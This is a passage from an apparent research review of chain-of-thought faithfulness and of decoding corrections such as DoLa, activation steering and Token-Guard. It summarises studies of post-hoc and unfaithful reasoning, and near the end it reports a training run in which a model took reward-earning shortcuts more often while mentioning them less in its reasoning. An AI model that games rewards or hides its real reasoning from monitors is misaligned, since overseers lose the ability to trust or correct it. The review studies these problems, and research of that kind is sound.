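Ye and colleagues tested three models on 100 examples of each task. On GSM8K, the average scores were 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, they were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5. Gemma's negative score means that the full chain lowered its confidence, so the text did affect the model, though not in the way a reader would expect. Gemma still answered 99 percent of these puzzles correctly, so this effect could not be seen from its accuracy. Ye and colleagues interpret the negative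 score as a sign that Gemma had already found the answer and that the chain distracted it.

They also looked for the step, excluding the first, where corruption did the most damage. They place it 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps add little. But judging by the chain lengths they list, the damage peaked anywhere from 63 to 100 percent of the way through, and only three of the nine peaks fall between 70 and 85 percent. On PrOntoQA, the damage for Llama and DeepSeek peaked at the last step, which leaves no later text in which the influence could fade.

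Deleting the later steps also makes the score ambiguous, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. If the Microsoft chain ends at "Seattle", it contains a mistake and no longer mentions New Mexico or Santa Fe, and either change could lower the margin. Keeping the later steps would not fully solve the problem, because the model could copy "Santa Fe" from them without using the altered city.

### Removing concepts inside the model

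Finding information inside a model, as ITI's probes do, does not show that the model uses it. Ye and colleagues read the depth of nested brackets from Gemma's hidden states with 82 percent accuracy, even though the model got every answer on the task wrong. A stronger test is to remove the information and check whether the answer changes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a hidden state as a combination of a small number of active features, chosen from many thousands. They treat each feature as a concept. They ran a model once on the question alone and once on the question followed by its own chain, then identified the concepts active in both runs at the point where the model answers. Removing these shared concepts from the run without a chain gives

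Δp = p(answer) − p(answer with the shared concepts removed)

In the Microsoft example, a concept for New Mexico might be active in both runs. If removing it sharply lowers the probability of "Santa Fe", the direct answer relied on it.

Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of other active concepts, which had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the drop. Examples with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Studies that only compare a model's internal states with and without a chain could therefore overestimate how much the matching parts matter.

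Wang and colleagues also looked at what the influential concepts represented. For a question about Chinese folk art, some of these concepts matched ideas in the written chain, but others that strongly affected the answer did not appear in it. This suggests the chain was incomplete, though the evidence is a single case and relies on automatically generated descriptions of the concepts.

The test selects concepts by their activity in the two runs, not by what the chain states, so it does not directly measure whether the answer depends on the written steps. A model that did not use its chain and computed the answer again from the question would activate "New Mexico" both times and could get a high Δp. Removing the shared concepts from the run with the chain had similar effects, but this does not show that the written text activated them. Wang and colleagues also include only questions on which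 both runs give the same answer, which excludes those where the chain changed the answer.

### How a correction can mislead the tests

All these tests assume that the experimenter changes one thing and the model alone produces what follows. If a token-level correction stays on during the test, the result reflects both the model and the correction.

If an experimenter changes "Albuquerque" to "Seattle" and lets the model continue with DoLa on, DoLa may lead it to write "Albuquerque" in the next sentence. The final answer then stays Santa Fe and appears not to depend on the chain, even though the model may have relied entirely on the repaired text. For example, if inserted mistakes normally change 60 percent of answers and DoLa repairs half of the mistakes, only 30 percent of answers will change, even though the model relies on its text as much as before.

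The test can also make answers seem more dependent on the chain than they are. DeCoRe favours tokens that depend on information retrieved from earlier text, so it might make the model follow the inserted "Seattle" more closely.

Replacing the chain can change the correction. DoLa's repetition penalty lowers the score of "Santa Fe" in the answer if the chain has already mentioned it. Replacing the chain with dots removes that penalty, so the answer may change even if the model's own prediction stays the same.

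Tests of confidence have a similar problem. SLED gives tokens outside its shortlist a logit of about −1000, so the margin used by Ye and colleagues would become very large whenever the best wrong answer was not on the shortlist. Activation steering adds a vector that could itself activate some of the concepts Wang and colleagues remove.

In a hint test, a correction can change which questions count toward the acknowledgement rate. If the correction stops the model from following half of the hints, the rate could rise or fall even if the model discloses the same information on each question. A fair comparison uses only questions on which the hint changes the answer both with and without the correction.

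Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) came close to testing a correction this way in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They adapted ITI to target faithfulness instead of factuality. They scored chains by cutting them short and steered the model towards high scores. They report minimal success.

Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret if the steering was on while the model answered from the shortened chains. A vector selected to raise this score could do so by making the model less certain early on, without making it rely more on the written steps.

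### The four-condition comparison

To separate these effects, an experimenter can run the same questions with the correction off, on for the chain only, on for the answer only, and on for both. In each condition, the experimenter first records the answer after the finished chain, then inserts the same kind of mistake into the chain, such as replacing Albuquerque and New Mexico with Seattle and Washington. The experimenter should cut off both the original and altered chains before they name a capital, so that the model cannot copy the answer. The model then answers without writing more steps, so the correction cannot repair the chain.

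The percentages below are invented.

| Correction | Answers changed by the mistake | Difference from "off" |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 60% | – |
| Chain only | 55% | −5 points |
| Answer only | 40% | −20 points |
| Chain and answer | 20% | −40 points |

Of the 40-point difference between the first and last rows, only 5 points appear when the model answers on its own from a corrected chain. Another 20 come from the correction acting on the answer, and the remaining 15 appear only when it acts on both. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore give the misleading impression that the correction made the chain much less important.

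To measure repair, the experimenter does a second run, inserting "Seattle" at the same place and letting the model finish the chain, once with the correction on and once with it off. The correction is off for the answer both times. If fewer answers change when the correction was on for the chain, and the text returns to Albuquerque more often, the correction has repaired some of the mistakes.

With activation steering, the stored keys and values would also carry the steering vector's effects into the answer. To prevent this, the experimenter should have the unsteered model process the finished text from the beginning.

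The hint test requires eight runs per question, one with the hint and one without it in each of the four conditions. It also requires enough questions to detect the 5-point difference in the table. With the 1,200 questions that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, that difference would be about 2.5 times its standard error if the two conditions are treated as separate samples. With the 229 StrategyQA questions that Liu and colleagues used to test USteer, it would be about the same size as its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance.

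## Does a corrected chain still explain how the answer was reached?

A corrected chain can still explain the answer if the later steps use the corrected token and the correction affects the answer only through the text. A correction to the logits can meet both conditions. Activation steering may not meet the second, because the vector it adds can also change the answer directly.

### The arguments for and against

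Suppose a model was about to write that Microsoft began in Seattle, and DoLa made it write "Albuquerque". A critic could object that the word was not the model's own choice, so the chain no longer shows how the model would have reasoned. DoLa picked the word because its probability rose between an early layer and the last one, and this appears nowhere in the chain. The model may also compute its answer from the question alone, without using the new word.

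The argument that a corrected chain still explains the answer is that a model's later steps depend on which tokens are in the text, not on how they were chosen. In the earlier example, the final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.45 and "Albuquerque" 0.40, so ordinary sampling would write "Albuquerque" in 40 percent of chains. If DoLa changes that token to "Albuquerque" and changes nothing else, the text and the stored keys and values are the same as in one of those sampled chains. If DoLa is then off for the rest of the chain, the model gives every possible continuation the same probability in both cases and relies on "Albuquerque" equally in both.

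The notation of Jia and colleagues, with P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, makes this more precise. Let K record whether a correction was on while the model wrote the chain. For a logit method that is off during the answer,

I(K; A | P, C) = 0

When the prompt and the chain are known, knowing whether the correction ran adds no information about the answer. With steering, however, it can add information because of the stored activations.

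The link from text to answer therefore does not depend on whether the model or DoLa chose the token. The chain still omits the reason the token was chosen, but an ordinary chain does not explain its opening facts either, and if sampling had produced "Albuquerque", part of the cause would have been a random number. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* (2025) suggests that the statements in a chain generally serve a purpose, so a model leaves out information when mentioning it brings no benefit. A model has even less opportunity to mention a correction than a misleading hint, because it can read the hint in the prompt, but nothing in the context records that DoLa acted.

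Random sampling and correction differ in their effects over many chains. Sampling follows the model's own probabilities, so a large sample shows what the model tends to write. A correction shifts those tendencies in a consistent direction, so the chains reflect the model and the decoder together. That combined behavior is what matters to someone who always runs the model with DoLa on, but it would mislead someone who uses corrected chains to find out what the model has learned, or who later switches the correction off.

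Software could supply part of the missing reason by marking each word the correction changed and showing the word the model originally ranked first. A logit method could do this directly because it has both the original and the corrected prediction at each token. Activation steering would need a second, unsteered pass.

### A logit correction that later steps use

In the best case, the model reads "Albuquerque", continues to New Mexico and answers Santa Fe because of what it has written. If an experimenter changes the place names to Seattle and Washington and ends the chain there, the model answers Olympia. The chain doesn't explain why it contains "Albuquerque", but it does show how the model got from that word to the answer.

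This is more likely when the model has not settled on an answer before it starts writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measured this in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether some behaviour is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

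Cox and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the last token before the chain, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's activation space. For a new question, they measured how closely the activation aligned with that direction.

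These predictions were scored by the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question ranks above a randomly chosen "no" question, so guessing would give 0.5. The score was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and social behaviour, between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. The chain also helped most overall on logic, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, for example, from 65.4 to 89.6 percent. The models seem to have worked out more of the logic answers while writing the chain, which gives a corrected token more opportunity to affect the result.

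The Microsoft question is closer to the logic problems, because a model normally needs the city before it can find the state. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* likewise found that when a question called for step-by-step mathematics, models were less likely to justify an answer they had already computed.

Whether a chain explains the answer also depends on the type of model. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found that, on commonsense and analytical reasoning problems, models trained on the chains of a stronger reasoning model relied heavily on their own chains. Instruction-tuned models and other reasoning models often used the chain to justify an answer they had already reached. Correcting the same token could therefore change the answer in one model but not in another.

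### A logit correction that the answer bypasses

Now suppose the model's answer is already fixed as Santa Fe before it names any city. DoLa replaces "Seattle" with "Albuquerque", and the chain goes from Albuquerque to New Mexico to Santa Fe, in the same words as before. But when the experimenter puts Seattle and Washington back, the answer is still Santa Fe. A reader who has only the text cannot tell the two cases apart.

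If the model has instead settled on Olympia, the corrected chain may read "Albuquerque is in New Mexico, so the answer is Olympia", where the break in the argument is obvious. A correction that the model bypassed in reaching its answer is therefore hardest to detect when the answer is right.

Models often give the same answer without their chains on the questions that Cox and colleagues used. For each of 20 combinations of model and task, the researchers took 50 correct responses and replaced the chain with an ellipsis. In 18 combinations, at most 20 percent of the answers changed. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored each step by its causal contribution to the model's final prediction. Only a small subset of steps had much influence, and the others, which they call decorative, merely looked like reasoning.

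However, a model that does not need its chain may still follow it. When Cox and colleagues rewrote the chains to support the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task, even though writing a chain had improved accuracy least on that task. Similarly, a model that would answer Olympia without a chain might switch to Santa Fe if its chain is corrected to say "Albuquerque".

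### Steering that changes the text and the answer together

Activation steering can produce the same chain in another way. The steering vector may make the model write "Albuquerque" and also make it favour "Santa Fe", without the first causing the second. The chain then looks like a sensible route to the answer, but both were caused by the vector, which does not appear in the text.

Cox and colleagues showed that steering can change the reasoning and the answer together. They took the direction that predicted a model's answer and added it at every token after the prompt, pushing the model away from an answer it had got right. This changed the answer more often than adding random orthogonal vectors of the same length. On one sports question, which the unsteered model had answered correctly from a true premise, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi, a footballer, is a basketball player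 and gave the opposite answer.

They call this confabulation, meaning that the model invents a false premise to support the steered answer. In other chains, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. A vector that favoured "Olympia" in the Microsoft example could lead the model to write that the company began in Seattle, or to correctly name Albuquerque and New Mexico and then answer Olympia anyway. A careful reader would notice the error in the second chain. The first contains a valid argument, so the reader would have to know where Microsoft was founded to spot the false premise.

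The vectors in this experiment represented "yes" and "no", so they were quite different from the truthful directions that ITI uses. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning* provides a closer comparison. It identifies a "correctness direction", which represents whether the model considers each option in a multiple-choice question correct. Steering along that direction made models invent a chain in support of the option. A factuality vector might similarly change which answer the model favours, and the model would then write reasoning to support it, although neither experiment tested such a vector.

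When the vector pushes towards a true answer, the text may contain no false statements, and only an experiment can show what role the text played. Suppose the unsteered model gives "Santa Fe" a probability of 10 percent after writing its own chain about Seattle, while the steered model writes a chain about Albuquerque and gives "Santa Fe" 90 percent. The experimenter then has the unsteered model read the Albuquerque chain from the beginning up to the name of the state. If the probability is now 85 percent, the text accounts for nearly all of the gain. If it is 20 percent, most of the gain came through the activations, and the chain is a poor explanation of the answer.

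Cox and colleagues did not separate these routes. Their vector was still on when the model wrote its answer, so it may have directly influenced the final "yes" or "no", as they acknowledge. Large vectors also damaged the reasoning in general. Even random ones changed up to about half of the answers, as many as guessing between two options would. Steering had little success on the one reasoning model they tried. This is good evidence that small instruction-tuned models can write a chain to fit an answer produced by steering, but weak evidence about larger or more recent models.

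### Silent recovery before and after a correction

Bypassed corrections are hard to count directly, but silent recovery gives some idea of how common they could be. If a model reaches the right answer despite a wrong number in its chain, it probably didn't need that number to be right. Yee and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, none of which is a reasoning model.

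They began with correct chains for math word problems and changed one number essential to the answer. They deleted everything after the change, let the model continue, and had people read the results. In one experiment, they made the changed number either 1 or 101 too large. The table pools their four sets of problems.

| Model | Size of error | Open recovery | Silent recovery | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
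| GPT-4 | 1 | 55.6% | 20.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 87.5% | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 3.1% | 61.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 2.0% | 87.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 4.4% | 44.2% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 16.2% | 72.7% | 11.0% |

All three models recovered more often from the large error, which is easier to notice. The additional recoveries were open in GPT-4, where silent ones became rarer, but all silent in Claude 3 Opus.

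Typing errors had a similar effect. Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters in the text before the wrong number, without changing the other numbers, to give the model more reason to expect mistakes. GPT-4's open recoveries rose from 57 to 72 percent, while its silent recoveries fell from 20 to 15 percent. Claude 3 Opus recovered silently in 98 percent of cases, up from 65 percent.

Another experiment, using only GPT-4, varied the position of the error. When the model had apparently miscopied a number stated earlier, it recovered openly in 66 percent of cases and silently in 31 percent. When a miscalculated number had appeared once, it recovered openly in 57 percent and silently in 20 percent. When the same miscalculated number had already appeared twice, open recovery fell to 18 percent, but silent recovery was still 23 percent.

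Because open and silent recovery responded so differently, Yee and colleagues conclude that they involve distinct mechanisms. A model might instead recover through a single mechanism, while something else determines whether its output mentions the mistake. Either way, the number of mistakes mentioned is a poor guide to how many the model recovered from.

Yee and colleagues call open recoveries faithful and silent ones unfaithful. They judge only whether the text validly supports the conclusion, not whether the answer depended on that text. They also count a recovery as faithful if the model writes the right number immediately after the wrong one without mentioning the change. If the text had to note the error, more recoveries would count as silent than the table shows.

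The inserted errors may also be atypical. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty chains that GPT-4 had written by itself, and only 7 contained a calculation error that GPT-4 introduced and carried forward. In another 6, GPT-4 tried to skip intermediate steps, which resembles silent recovery.

Reasoning models write many more explicit checks, so they may more often recover from errors visibly in the chain. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that some reasoning models also use their chains to justify answers after the fact, so frequent checking doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the written steps.

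Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state where Microsoft began, and 100 of its reasoning chains wrongly name Seattle as the city. Of these, 60 recover silently and answer Santa Fe, 10 recover openly, and 30 answer Olympia. If a logit correction makes the model write "Albuquerque" instead in all 100 chains, every chain leads to Santa Fe.

The correction raises accuracy from 70 to 100 percent by changing 30 answers. It also reduces the number of chains whose text does not fit their answer from 60 to zero, so a reader would judge the reasoning far more trustworthy. But in those 60 chains, the correction changes only the text. The model still reaches the answer in a way that does not require the right city, and the 60 silent recoveries return if an experimenter changes "Albuquerque" back to "Seattle". The chains look more faithful because the correction removed the mismatch between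 text and answer that showed they were not.

The 60 recoveries prove that the model can reach Santa Fe when the text misleads it, but not that it ignores "Albuquerque" when the text is right. It may use both the text and its memory, either of which would be enough to produce the answer. If the probability of "Santa Fe" drops from 99 to 80 percent when "Seattle" is put back in the text, the written city had some influence even though the answer is the same.

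An alternative to overwriting an error is to encourage the model to point it out. Yee and colleagues replaced "Let's think step by step" with a prompt that also asked the model to notice and fix mistakes. Claude 3 Opus's open recoveries rose from 3 to 15 percent, and its silent ones fell from 65 to 60 percent. Most recoveries were still silent, but the new prompt made more of them visible in the text without hiding any error.

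### Contrastive decoding that ties the reasoning to the answer

Changing token scores can also strengthen the link between a chain and its answer. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used contrastive decoding to do this. The researchers had found that language models often write empty explanations. For example, when asked why a Bengal cat could not survive on pancakes alone, GPT-3 wrote that a Bengal cat cannot survive eating only pancakes. Of 100 explanations GPT-3 wrote for answers it had been given, 42 percent contained no new information and 37 percent did not justify the answer.

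Their method gives a 20-billion-parameter model, the teacher, a question with its correct answer and asks for the reason. The reference is the same model with a wrong answer, or no answer, in the prompt. Each token w receives the score

score(w) = p(w | right answer) + log [ p(w | right answer) / p(w | wrong answer) ]

In the Microsoft example, the right answer is Santa Fe and the wrong one could be Olympia. "Microsoft" is about equally likely with either answer, so the second term is close to zero. "Albuquerque" should be much more likely when the model is explaining Santa Fe, so the contrast raises its score.

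Wang and colleagues measured how much the explanations improved another model's accuracy in guessing the correct answer. On StrategyQA, explanations from greedy decoding raised accuracy by 26.0 points, and those produced by contrast with a wrong answer raised it by 33.0. The contrastive method also did better than greedy decoding on the three other sets of questions. People who read 100 explanations judged that 63 percent supported the answer, compared with 48 percent for greedy decoding. Nearly all of the text was still grammatical.

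The teacher's explanations are not faithful accounts of how it reached its answers, since it received each answer before writing the explanation. Wang and colleagues used these explanations to train a smaller model, the student, which writes its reasoning before answering. To try to stop the student from answering directly from the question, they also trained it to give a wrong answer after reading an explanation for that answer.

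The table gives the student's results on StrategyQA. The score again measures how much another model's guesses improve, but here that model guesses the student's answer.

| Training explanations | Also trained to follow wrong explanations | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | no | 19.4 | 61.5% |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | no | 20.8 | 60.6% |
| Greedy decoding | yes | 25.6 | 60.7% |
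| Contrast with a wrong answer | yes | 29.4 | 60.8% |

Most of the improvement came from training the student to follow an explanation even when it is wrong, which added 6.2 points on its own. The contrast alone added only 1.4, and the two together added 10.0, with little change in accuracy.

A high score means the text helps someone predict the answer, but a student that chose its answer first and then wrote a good justification could also score highly. When Wang and colleagues corrected the student's written explanations, its answers improved more than those of models trained in other ways, which is better evidence that it used its reasoning. Factuality corrections made while such a student is reasoning would probably also improve its answers, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

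### Steering a model to mention what influenced it

Steering can target the missing information itself. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) looks for directions inside reasoning models that distinguish faithful from unfaithful chains, and steers along them. In the best case, this recovered 46 percent of the unfaithful chains, with side effects below 5 percent.

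Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely this works. They added misleading hints, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, to multiple-choice questions and steered three models towards mentioning the hints. Only the largest model, Gemma-3-12B, improved reliably. With the professor's hint, the share of its chains that mentioned the hint rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU and 10 on BIG-Bench Hard. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share rose by 7 points, averaged over four kinds of hint. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3.5-9B changed little overall.

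The two studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Occhipinti and colleagues calculate recovery only among initially unfaithful chains and report the harm to other chains separately. Nguyen and colleagues subtract the number of chains that stopped mentioning the hint from the number that started. With the professor's hint on GPQA, 22 percent of Gemma-3-12B's chains gained a mention and 16 percent lost one, for a net gain of 6 points. Much of the steering's effect there was to change which chains mentioned the hint.

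The gain on MMLU is more convincing. The share of answers that matched the hint hardly changed, rising from 32 to 35 percent. It would have risen more if the vector had increased mentions by drawing the model's attention to the hint. Among the answers that matched, the share whose chain did not mention the hint fell from 31 to 5 percent. Each test had only 129 to 165 questions, so this is a drop from around 15 answers to two or three.

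Nguyen and colleagues also built a vector from a single target text that states an intention to consider the hints in the problem, without naming a specific hint. This vector worked about as well as those built for the professor's hint. The side effects were modest, with accuracy falling by at most 7 points and the share of repetitive or incoherent chains rising by 2 to 3 points on average.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that mentioning a hint does not establish faithfulness in the usual sense. With steering, 89 percent of Gemma-3-12B's chains on MMLU mentioned the hint, but only 35 percent of its answers matched it. Many of these chains may have mentioned the professor's opinion and then rejected it, which can be honest. Others may have mentioned it without using it in their reasoning. A single language model did all the scoring, and no one checked its judgments against human ones.

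The same steering could not make a model disclose a factuality correction, because the model receives no information that one occurred. The steering might still make a corrected chain more complete in other respects. For example, if the professor's opinion had led the model towards Seattle, a chain that included this influence would give the reader a reason to doubt the city even before DoLa replaced it.

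Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage in steering over training, because training that puts pressure on a model's reasoning can teach it to hide things. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an example. In a small training run, not part of any production model, pressure against shortcuts that earn reward without properly doing the task also reached the model's written reasoning. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of the shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts taken without any mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate.

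A factuality decoder does not change the model's weights, so running one cannot teach the model to conceal anything. But if developers trained the model on the corrected chains, it would learn to write "Albuquerque" in its reasoning whether or not it uses the city to find the answer.

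## Where in the chain should a correction be made, and how large should it be?

A correction works best before the model has built on a mistake. A later correction has to be large enough to remove everything that depends on that mistake. A decoder can correct every token, correct only when a warning signal (a trigger) fires, rewrite a whole step, or delete part of the chain and continue from an earlier point.

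Suppose the model has already wrongly written "Microsoft was founded in Seattle, which is in". The true continuation is "Washington", which leads to Olympia. If a correction changes the continuation to "New Mexico", the model may correctly answer Santa Fe, but the chain now puts Seattle in New Mexico. No next word can repair the argument unless the model later retracts "Seattle". Huang describes the same problem with people's names. Changing the words after a wrong name may give a fluent sentence about the wrong person, whereas undoing the name can change whom the sentence is about.

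### Correcting every token

Applying a correction at every token avoids the need to locate mistakes, but the added computation varies widely by method. Contrasting the model's predictions with those of a small second model adds little. The method in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (2024) adds more, because it runs each of the seven most probable candidate tokens through the model before choosing one. A probe estimates the model's confidence from each resulting activation, and the method picks the candidate with the highest weighted average of probability and confidence.

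An always-on correction also changes tokens that were fine. Sun's adapter, for example, disturbed the text throughout. An always-on correction may also bring no benefit. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, applied a fixed steering vector to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any trigger. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 29.0 percent with steering and 28.8 percent without it, and the number of AIME problems solved fell from 5 to 1 out of 60.

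### Can a trigger find the right places?

Lu and colleagues used their questions about internet protocols to compare seven ways of detecting false content in long chains. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a false case above a correct one, so guessing scores 50.

| Detector | Sign of a false statement | AUROC | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about the next token | 53.1 | minutes |
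| Spectral entropy | Irregular patterns in internal signals | 50.1 | minutes |
| Attention strength | Attention spread thinly over the text | 45.9 | minutes |
| HDM2 | Verdict of a separate detection model | 45.5 | minutes |
| CCP | Token probabilities that suggest unstable meaning | 41.2 | hours |
| SelfCheckGPT | Disagreement between repeated outputs | 71.4 | hours |
| Semantic entropy | Different meanings among repeated outputs | 85.2 | days |

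The fast detectors do little or no better than guessing. Spectral entropy caught 92 percent of the false cases, but only by flagging many correct ones too. The two detectors that work have the model answer many times and compare the results. Semantic entropy took up to two hours on a text of 1,014 tokens, which is too slow for a decoder to run before every step.

Even semantic entropy can fail on long chains. It was lower in some wrong chains than in correct ones because the model kept returning to the same false claim, which made its outputs more alike.

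A trigger based on uncertainty about the next token would miss nearly half of the cliff tokens Ko and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, because the model was nearly certain when it chose them. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) found that the gap between the two highest probabilities measures confidence better than entropy does, but a trigger that looks for a small gap would miss these tokens too, since the gap is large when the model is nearly certain.

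### A trigger that goes back one token

Gupta and Kumar combined uncertainty with a second signal, a reversal in which the hidden state at layer 16 points in largely the opposite direction from the state at the previous token. Their method fires when the cosine similarity between the two states is below −0.6 and the early readout at that layer has an entropy above 2.5. A reversal alone is not enough because 78 percent of low-entropy reversals occurred during correct reasoning.

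When the trigger fires, the decoder discards the new token, adds a steering vector at layer 16 and chooses again. The vector comes from a set of 142 that Gupta and Kumar built by comparing the model's states in its own wrong solutions with its states while reading correct ones.

The method raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 28.8 to 44.0 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for a majority vote over 16 solutions. On GSM8K it raised accuracy only from 79.8 to 81.6 percent, while voting reached 88.1 percent. It made no difference on the AIME problems.

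Huang recommends separating the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that a correction fixes) from the harm rate (the share of right answers that it makes wrong). Readers can work out both for MATH-500 from Gupta and Kumar's significance test. The reported statistic is consistent with 80 answers changing from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, which gives a repair rate of 22 percent (80 of 356) and a harm rate of 3 percent (4 of 144).

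The low harm rate is reassuring because the trigger often fired unnecessarily. On a set of 200 problems, 22 percent of those it flagged would not have ended in a wrong answer without a correction. It also flagged only 27 percent of the problems that would have. Both figures are based on whether the answer was wrong, so they don't show whether the trigger found the token responsible.

The corrected tokens may not have produced the whole gain. The decoder went back 1.6 times per problem on average, and each return required one extra pass, yet total token use roughly tripled to 752. So the solutions themselves must have become much longer, and the additional reasoning may account for some of the improvement.

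Layer 14 was the best layer for predicting wrong answers, ahead of layer 16, but not the best for correcting them. Running the method there gave an accuracy of only 29.2 percent, possibly because Gupta and Kumar had calibrated the steering vectors for layer 16.

This method changes few tokens, so it should leave most of the prose intact. But like other steering methods, it can influence the answer directly, without going through the text. It also goes back only one token, so if the trigger fires at "Washington", the decoder can replace "Washington" but not the earlier "Seattle".

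### Does the model know the right word?

Finding the right place for a correction is not enough if the model lacks the correct fact. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separated errors on facts a model knows from errors on facts it lacks. They asked three models each trivia question six times, and counted a model as knowing the fact if all six answers were right and as not knowing it if none were.

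The researchers then reworded the prompts until the models made mistakes on questions they normally answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses. Finally, the researchers shifted the activations of 48 attention heads away from those typical of errors and towards those typical of correct answers.

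On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21 percent of errors on known facts but only 5 to 7 percent of errors on unknown ones. The pattern held for all three models and all four kinds of prompt. The difference is good evidence that steering mostly helps a model express what it has already learned. The effect is modest even on known facts. The answers were at most five tokens long, so the figures may differ inside a chain of reasoning.

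Simhi and colleagues also found that models sometimes make these mistakes with high certainty, and that existing remedies that work well on average fail disproportionately in such cases.

A small correction at the right token may be enough if the model can already name Albuquerque, in other contexts, as the city where Microsoft was founded. If the model never learned this, contrasting its layers can't recover the answer, and the correction has to come from a document or another model.

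### Token-Guard

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, combine corrections of several sizes. After a prompt that tells the model to rely on the input, the method has four stages:

1. It scores each candidate token as 0.6 · similarity + 0.4 · probability. The similarity is the cosine between the candidate's hidden state and the average state of the tokens accepted so far. Candidates below 0.4 drop out.
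2. Consecutive accepted tokens form a segment. The segment's score combines its token scores (with a weight of 0.5), the smoothness of the change from one hidden state to the next (0.3) and its similarity to the input (0.2). The method keeps segments above 0.75 and discards those below 0.55.
3. In a segment between these limits, the model rewrites the lowest-scoring token and its two neighbours, up to three times. Later segments stay as they are.
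4. The method assembles the surviving segments into candidate chains, without relying on their original order, and scores each chain for factual consistency F and logical coherence L. The combined score is FL / (F + L − FL). A chain below 0.7 leads to a new attempt, and after two failed rounds the output is "cannot answer".

The last test is strict. If F and L are both 0.8, the combined score is 0.67 and the chain fails. The test for single tokens is much looser. A candidate with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.42 and passes even if its probability is close to zero. "Seattle" would probably pass easily, since it is probable and close in meaning to a text about Microsoft.

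Zhu and colleagues measured F1, the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. Averaged over seven test sets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.6 with an ordinary chain of thought and 51.0 with Token-Guard, while Qwen3-8B scored 45.1 and 54.0. On one test set with long documents, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 15.7 with Token-Guard and 32.7 without it.

The researchers removed the parts one at a time on two of the sets to see which mattered. F1 fell from 56.2 to 37.3 without the token scores, 43.9 without the special prompts, 49.7 without the segment scores and 52.1 without the final stage. The prompts tell the model to use the document but also prescribe the form of the answer, so part of the gain may come from wording that matches the reference better.

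Token-Guard averaged 113 seconds and 12,113 tokens per question, compared with 10 seconds and 777 tokens for an ordinary chain. The main comparison does not include a majority vote over about 15 ordinary chains, which would use about the same number of tokens.

Token-Guard could also make a chain less faithful. If the third stage replaces "Seattle" with "Albuquerque" but keeps a later segment about Washington, the old plan remains after the correction, as it did in Mouseli and Moayedi's edited agents. The fourth stage can place a step before the text the model derived it from, so the reader sees the argument in an order the model never produced.

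### Rewriting a step against a document

When the model lacks a fact, a larger correction can bring in evidence. In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), a model writes one relation at a time, such as (Microsoft, founded in, Albuquerque). A second model, the verifier, compares each relation with supplied passages and with the earlier steps before the first model may continue. If the passages do not support the step, the verifier returns a written diagnosis and advice, and the first model rewrites the step, up to three times.

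Across five models and 3,000 questions that each need several facts, accuracy averaged 8.8 points higher than with the best alternative. When the models checked their own steps instead of relying on an outside check, average accuracy fell from 76.7 to 75.2 percent, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 80.7 to 75.1.

The conditions favoured the method. Each question came with ten passages that included the right ones, and Kwon and colleagues had removed the 3 to 14 percent of validation questions for which they could find no supported line of reasoning. They had also trained the verifier on examples from the same three benchmarks. In practice, a search may return an outdated or mistaken passage, and the verifier would then enforce a step that the passage supports but that is false.

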